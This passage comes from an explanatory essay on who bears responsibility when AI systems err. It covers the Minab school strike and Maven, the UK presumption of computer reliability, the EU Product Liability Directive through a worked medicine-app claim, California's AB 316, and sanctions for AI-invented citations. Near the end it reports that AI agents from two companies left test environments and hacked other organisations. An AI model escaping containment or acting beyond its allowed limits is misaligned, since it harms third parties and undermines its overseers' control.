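But someone must still decide how the machine will rank the patients. The Stanford vaccine list also rationed something scarce, and when Stanford's leaders pointed to complex algorithms, they drew attention away from whoever had approved the method. A gap in responsibility is easier to tolerate if the people who set the rules publish and defend them. Danaher also warns that when gaps are left, people who want to punish someone for a serious harm may pick the wrong person. This worry seems reasonable, since some jurors shifted the AI's share of the fault to the victim or the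 user.

### The nearest human

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers by leaving the operator with the blame.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to several disasters, including the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification process recognised, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could be at fault. In a more recent example, a medical chatbot recommends a harmful combination of drugs, and the hospital blames the nurse who was supposed to check its advice.

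Elish's argument allows for operators being at fault, and the nurse may well have been careless. But the hospital also needs to ask how many recommendations the nurse had to check in an hour and whether the screen showed the patient's other drugs. The experiments on manual mode suggest that observers often don't ask these questions once they know that a human could, in theory, have stepped in.

### The strike on a school in Minab

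On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. It also reports that Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, acknowledged in May that a Pentagon inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

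In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building and had not hit it by accident while attacking a military site next door. This conclusion does not rule out that they mistook the school for a military building.

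The Pentagon had still not published its own findings on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Lawmakers had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials planned to withhold them until after 3 November at the earliest.

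Accounts of the cause therefore come mainly from unnamed officials. In March, a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a preliminary finding that the military had probably relied on outdated information about the target. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the military's computer systems did not share information. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that adds staff cuts and over-reliance on AI to these causes.

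The AI in question is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combines radar, satellite and other data into one picture of the battlefield and proposes ways to attack targets. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir denies there is any evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but it is not publicly known what part, if any, Claude played in this strike.

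Erfan's headline blames AI, while Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blames people. The contrast is misleading because over-relying on a machine is something people do. Erfan's article also lists AI as only one of several factors and attributes the list to officials involved in an unreleased review.

If the press accounts are right, Minab is a poor example of Matthias's responsibility gap. The military's information was out of date, and at least one analyst had noticed a change. None of the reported failures involved a learned system behaving in a way nobody could have predicted, and an officer with a paper map of the same age could have made the same mistake. The case for a gap would be much stronger if there were evidence that Maven chose the school for a reason nobody could have foreseen. Danaher's argument for tolerating gaps does not apply either,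 because updating the records would not have required a tragic choice.

Nissenbaum's idea of "many hands" fits the reports better. The reports involve the people who maintained the target records, missed the analyst's note, cut the staff, planned the strike and approved it, and possibly those who built the software. Each may have known only some of the facts. That is a reason to examine what each could have known, but it does not excuse them all.

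Elish's work is a reason to look beyond the person who approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that does not establish how much the person could have known. Semafor reports that public information showed a school at the site, and that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that it was a military target. The Decoder reports that roughly 1,000 targets were suggested on the first day, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets at the same time, but an inquiry would still need to establish who was supposed to compare old and new pictures, and whether they had time.

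The argument about choosing to use a risky system applies to more senior people. According to Erfan, the military relied on Maven for work that used to take human analysts hours. If so, whoever decided to drop the analysts' checks should answer for that decision, even if Maven worked as Palantir intended.

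## Who is liable for an error that nobody can trace?

Courts have to decide a case even if investigators never find the cause of an error. They rely on the burden of proof, the duty to prove a disputed fact. The party with this burden loses if the evidence is missing. In English and American civil cases, that party usually has to show that the fact is more likely than not to be true, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

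Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, normally by paying for it. A company can be liable even if it was careful. When nobody can explain an AI error, the outcome of a case often depends on which side was required to explain it.

### Presuming that the computer works

One solution is to assume that the computer worked correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that courts in England and Wales take this approach. No one has to find the cause of a disputed figure, and the person who disputes it loses if the cause can't be found.

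Before 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and the courts returned to presuming that computers work properly. Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, notes that this presumption speeds up cases and spares courts a technical examination of every system.

The presumption played a part in the Post Office scandal. Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built for the Post Office, was ordinary software, not a learned model. It showed shortfalls in the accounts of sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. The Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting, and courts convicted hundreds of innocent people. In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. Parliament quashed most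 of the remaining convictions in 2024.

The Post Office's conduct was another cause. In 2021, the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to investigate problems with Horizon properly or disclose them to the people it prosecuted. The presumption made this failure more damaging. Counsel explains that, in principle, little evidence is needed to rebut the presumption, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the record is reliable. But a sub-postmaster saw only the totals on the screen, while the evidence of bugs was in the files of Fujitsu and the Post Office.

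Even a very reliable system can be wrong in most of the cases that reach a court. Suppose an accounting system serves 10,000 shops and each month reports a false shortfall at 0.1% of them, or 10 shops. If theft causes five real shortfalls a month, two-thirds of the shortfalls investigators see are false. A court could convict an innocent person even after an expert truthfully testified that the system is 99.9% accurate.

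The presumption suits learned models even less well. They can give false answers without malfunctioning, so proof that the computer was working is weak evidence that its answer was true. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, objects that even a software expert may struggle to explain how an algorithm works and that defendants cannot meet the burden of proving it wrong, and it calls for shifting that burden.

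In January 2025, the UK Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In a press release, the government warned that cases could take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked correctly, and noted that rape cases often rely on digital evidence. It suggested treating text messages and social media posts differently from evidence that software itself generates. That distinction makes sense, because a phone that stores a message does much less to its content than a program that calculates a debt. The consultation has closed, but the law does not appear to have changed.

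### Easing the injured person's burden

By contrast, the European Union has made it easier for people injured by a defective product to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The change comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985. As under the old rules, the injured person also has to prove that they suffered damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

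The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the old rules covered products marketed before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date in May 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but an update that substantially modifies one makes it count as a new product.

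The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly covers software, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Its preamble names AI systems as an example, but also states that information is not a product. The EU's highest court had similarly ruled in 2021 that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes.

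A chatbot's wrong advice could fall on either side of that distinction. The preamble describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution", and a chatbot produces its advice by running. This wording favours the injured person, but no court has yet ruled on this under the new directive.

### One claim from start to finish

In an invented example, a woman takes 3 mg of a blood-thinning drug every day. In March 2027, she buys a newly released phone app that reads medicine labels and reminds her what to take. She photographs a box, the app tells her to take 8 mg, and a week later she is in hospital with internal bleeding. Her lost wages and medical bills come to €10,000.

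The app runs on another company's model and deletes each photo after reading it. She has thrown away the box. Her evidence is a screenshot, her doctor's prescription for 3 mg and her hospital records. When experts photograph similar boxes hundreds of times, the app reads every photo correctly.

The directive covers personal injury, and the app is software that its manufacturer marketed after the start date. She can sue the company whose name is on the app. She could also sue the model's developer, but only if a defect in the model made the app defective. If either company is outside the EU, the importer or the company's official representative can also be liable.

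She first asks the court to order the app company to disclose evidence. She needs enough facts to make her claim plausible, and the screenshot and the prescription should provide them. The court can order the company to hand over test results, records of similar errors and the app's instructions to the model, in a form she can understand. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees the documents.

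If the company refuses to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the app was defective. But the company has to disclose only the evidence it has, and it no longer has the photo. The preamble adds that a court should presume a defect if the law required a product to keep logs and the product had no means of keeping them. Whether that helps her depends on which logging rules applied to the app in 2027.

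A court must also presume a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Misreading a 3 as an 8 might qualify, but she can't prove that the app did this. She might instead have photographed her husband's medicine, or the pharmacy might have printed the wrong dose.

After hearing the experts, suppose the court puts these probabilities on the possible explanations:

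| Explanation | Whose part of the chain | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread a clear photo | Model developer | 25% |
| The app shrank the photo until the 3 looked like an 8 | App company | 20% |
| The system prompt told the model to guess unclear doses | App company | 15% |
| She photographed the wrong box | Patient | 25% |
| The pharmacy printed the wrong dose | Pharmacy | 15% |

No single explanation is more likely than not. If she had to prove that a particular company's own part had failed, she would lose against both the app company, which is 35% likely to be the source, and the developer, which is 25% likely, even though there is a 60% chance that one of them was.

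The directive avoids this problem because the manufacturer of the finished product is also liable for defective components it built in. She can therefore add the first three lines together without having to show which of them is true.

A probability of 60% might still be too low in countries whose courts normally require near-certainty. For such cases, the directive has a further presumption, which applies if the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving her case, in particular because of its technical complexity, and shows that a defect is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as a possible source of such difficulties and says that she need not explain how the AI system works, or even how its features make her case harder to prove. The directive does not put a number on "likely", so national courts will have to decide whether 60% is enough.

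If the court presumes a defect, the causal link is easier to establish. Courts must presume that link when the damage is typical of the defect, and bleeding is a typical result of too much blood thinner.

#### Is a rare error a defect?

The app company can try to rebut each presumption. Its best argument may be that one wrong reading does not make a product defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can expect or that the law requires. Suppose the app misreads one label in 100,000 and patients misread one in 1,000. The company could argue that its app is one of the safest ways to read a label.

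The directive sets no acceptable error rate. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the needs of the people the product is meant for. Under the preamble, a warning cannot cure a defect, so a notice that "AI can make mistakes" will not be enough. The preamble also states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. These passages favour the patient, but a court could still find that the public expects the app to be excellent but not perfect, and that finding would matter more than any of the presumptions.

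#### Defences

The company might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. It would have to prove that even the most advanced knowledge available anywhere was not enough to reveal the defect, not just that the company itself was unaware of it. This defence could become important for AI, since some faults are too rare for any practical amount of testing to find. But everyone in the industry knows that models sometimes misread images, so the result may depend on whether a court defines the defect as this particular misreading or as the general tendency to misread images. Member states can keep existing rules that exclude the defence, and can add new ones for certain types of product if the public interest justifies it.

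Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. This defence is not available when the defect comes from software or updates they still control, as they do with most AI products.

The patient's own conduct can reduce her compensation. She had been taking 3 mg, so the company could argue that she should have questioned a jump to 8 mg. If the court found her 20% at fault, it could award €8,000 instead of €10,000. A mistake by the pharmacist would not reduce the company's liability to her if the app was also defective.

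The app company may then try to recover some of the money from the model's developer. To do so, it has to show that the model was at fault, but the evidence gives only a 25% probability that it was. The directive shifts the problem of tracing the error from the patient to the companies, which are better able to keep records and agree in advance who will pay.

A claimant has three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to claim also normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. It may therefore expire before the claimant discovers the error.

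During the negotiations, industry groups objected that the presumptions came close to reversing the burden of proof. The preamble expressly states the aim of avoiding a reversal, and the patient must still show that a defect is likely. She would lose if the court thought she had probably photographed the wrong box. The objection is stronger where a court assumes that any complicated technology makes proof excessively difficult, because nearly every claim about AI would then qualify for the lower standard.

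### Losses that the directive leaves out

Claimants complain instead that the directive covers too few kinds of loss. It compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover property used only for work, data used for work, purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy.

The directive does not cover the bookkeeper's missing €310, both because the victim is a firm and because the loss is only money. It also does not cover consumers whose only loss from an AI agent is money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's position that customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses someone's savings.

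Victims of such losses must rely on other laws, mainly national rules on contracts and negligence. A contract can make tracing unnecessary. If the seller of the bookkeeping assistant had promised to include every bill in the total, the firm would need to show only that one was missing. But software sellers more often promise little and limit what they will pay. The directive forbids such limits only for the claims it covers.

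In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims based on fault. Under certain conditions, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Businesses as well as individuals could have used it, and it did not limit claims to the same short list of losses. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

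Members of the European Parliament are arguing about whether to revive the withdrawn proposal for AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies involved.

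Kokalari's reply does not fully answer the complaint. The AI Act consists mainly of duties that authorities enforce, and a fine against the developer does not compensate a firm that lost money.

### Refusing "the AI did it"

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. Without this rule, if nobody could explain why a system acted as it did, a company could argue that the system acted by itself and the company did not cause the harm. The section comes from the bill AB 316, which became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026.

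The section does not by itself make anyone liable. In an ordinary negligence case, an injured person still has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. They must identify something the defendant did wrong, such as skipping a test, but they do not have to explain what happened inside the model. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow.

The state's technology industry association and chamber of commerce objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting even relevant evidence about an AI system. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) describes a September 2025 amendment that dealt with this. A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or present evidence that somebody else was at fault.

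The ban stops a developer from arguing that the model acted on its own, but the exception for foreseeability still lets it argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the model would do. For a strange and very rare error, the second argument may work about as well as the first would have, so the ban leaves part of the responsibility gap open.

The Senate analysis found no case in which a defendant had won by blaming the AI. Its main example of a defendant trying this is a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares for travelling to a grandmother's funeral. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. But Air Canada accepted applications only before the flight, and it refused to give Moffatt the discount.

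The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected the argument and found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

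The tribunal decided this without finding out why the chatbot was wrong. Air Canada had not explained what kind of chatbot it was. It was enough that the airline had given a customer inaccurate information without taking reasonable care, and that the customer had reasonably relied on that information.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule through a link in the chatbot's reply. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The decision concerns a small sum and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply equally well to a modern assistant. A company chooses to put an assistant on its website and can test it first, while a customer usually has no reason to suspect that it is wrong.

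### Holding the user to a duty to check

Courts treat lawyers differently from airline customers. A lawyer who files a document vouches for it, and US federal rules require the lawyer to first make an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances. If the document cites an invented case, the judge can hold the lawyer responsible without knowing whether the error came from the model's training, its search tool or the lawyer's question, because the lawyer could have looked the case up.

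In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a document citing nonexistent cases generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the opposing lawyers could not find them. The judge accepted that lawyers may use AI, but held that they remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

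In September 2025, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* because 21 of the 23 case quotations in the lawyer's opening brief were invented. The court refused the opposing lawyers' request for costs, noting that they had not reported the false citations and seemed to have learned of them only from the court. The lawyer who filed the brief was responsible for the errors, but the opposing lawyers also had a chance to catch them.

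An English case shows how the duty applies when an error passes from one person to another. In June 2025, the High Court considered a claim against a Qatari bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research with the help of AI, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court referred the solicitor to the profession's regulator, even though the solicitor had never used the AI tool.

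A duty to check works well for untraceable errors when checking takes little effort and the user is trained to do it, as lawyers are. But punishing a manager who saw only the bookkeeping assistant's total would not make the next error easier to find.

Some lawyers object that the penalties let the sellers of legal AI tools off too lightly, since even tools that search real case databases make mistakes. But a firm that pays a fine may still have a claim against its supplier, depending on the contract. Penalties also have a limited effect on people who represent themselves, who account for many of the known cases and may not know how to look up a judgment. The number of US cases with invented references has kept rising since the first fines, although this may be partly because many more people now use AI for legal work.

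### Keeping the evidence

All these rules work better when somebody has kept a record of what happened. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires these records for "high-risk" systems, including those that help select job applicants or control access to essential services. It covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out.

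As adopted, the act requires developers to design high-risk systems to record important events automatically. Developers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Developers must also make human oversight possible, so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

The developer of a high-risk system has to tell the authorities if the system may have led to a death, serious damage to someone's health or another serious incident. The usual deadline is 15 days after the developer learns of the incident, or 10 days for a death. The duty begins once a link between the system and the incident is reasonably likely, even if the developer has not yet found the cause.

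These duties were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | New start date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for uses such as employment, education and essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that have their own EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

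The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change. Its preamble explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so companies faced a heavier burden than expected. The regulation also softened a duty that applied to all AI systems. Companies now only have to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

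The delay could matter to the patient with the medicine app. If the app counts as a high-risk medical device, the act's logging rules will not apply to it until August 2028, so in 2027 she can't rely on a breach of those rules to have the court presume a defect, though other laws on medical devices might help her. Even after the rules apply, the minimum period for keeping logs will be six months, while she has three years to sue. A developer could lawfully delete the decisive log before she learned she had a claim, unless another law required it to keep the log longer.

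The bookkeeper's assistant is not high-risk under the act, because adding up invoices is not one of the listed uses. So its seller has no duty under these rules to keep a log of the missing bill. The firm would have to ask for a log in its contract.

The act's duties for developers of general-purpose models already apply. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

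Anthropic and OpenAI may be the first to face such a case. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies after their AI agents left test environments and hacked other organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it asked both companies for information in October and is assessing their replies.

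The Commission would not have to show which part of each system caused the break-ins. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. But the act exempts research, and both sets of incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the act covers such incidents.

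A fine would not compensate the organisations that the agents hacked. The Product Liability Directive would not help them either. It compensates only individuals, and it does not hold a manufacturer liable for a product that it has neither marketed nor put into service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new liability law to cover testing and development as well. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc.
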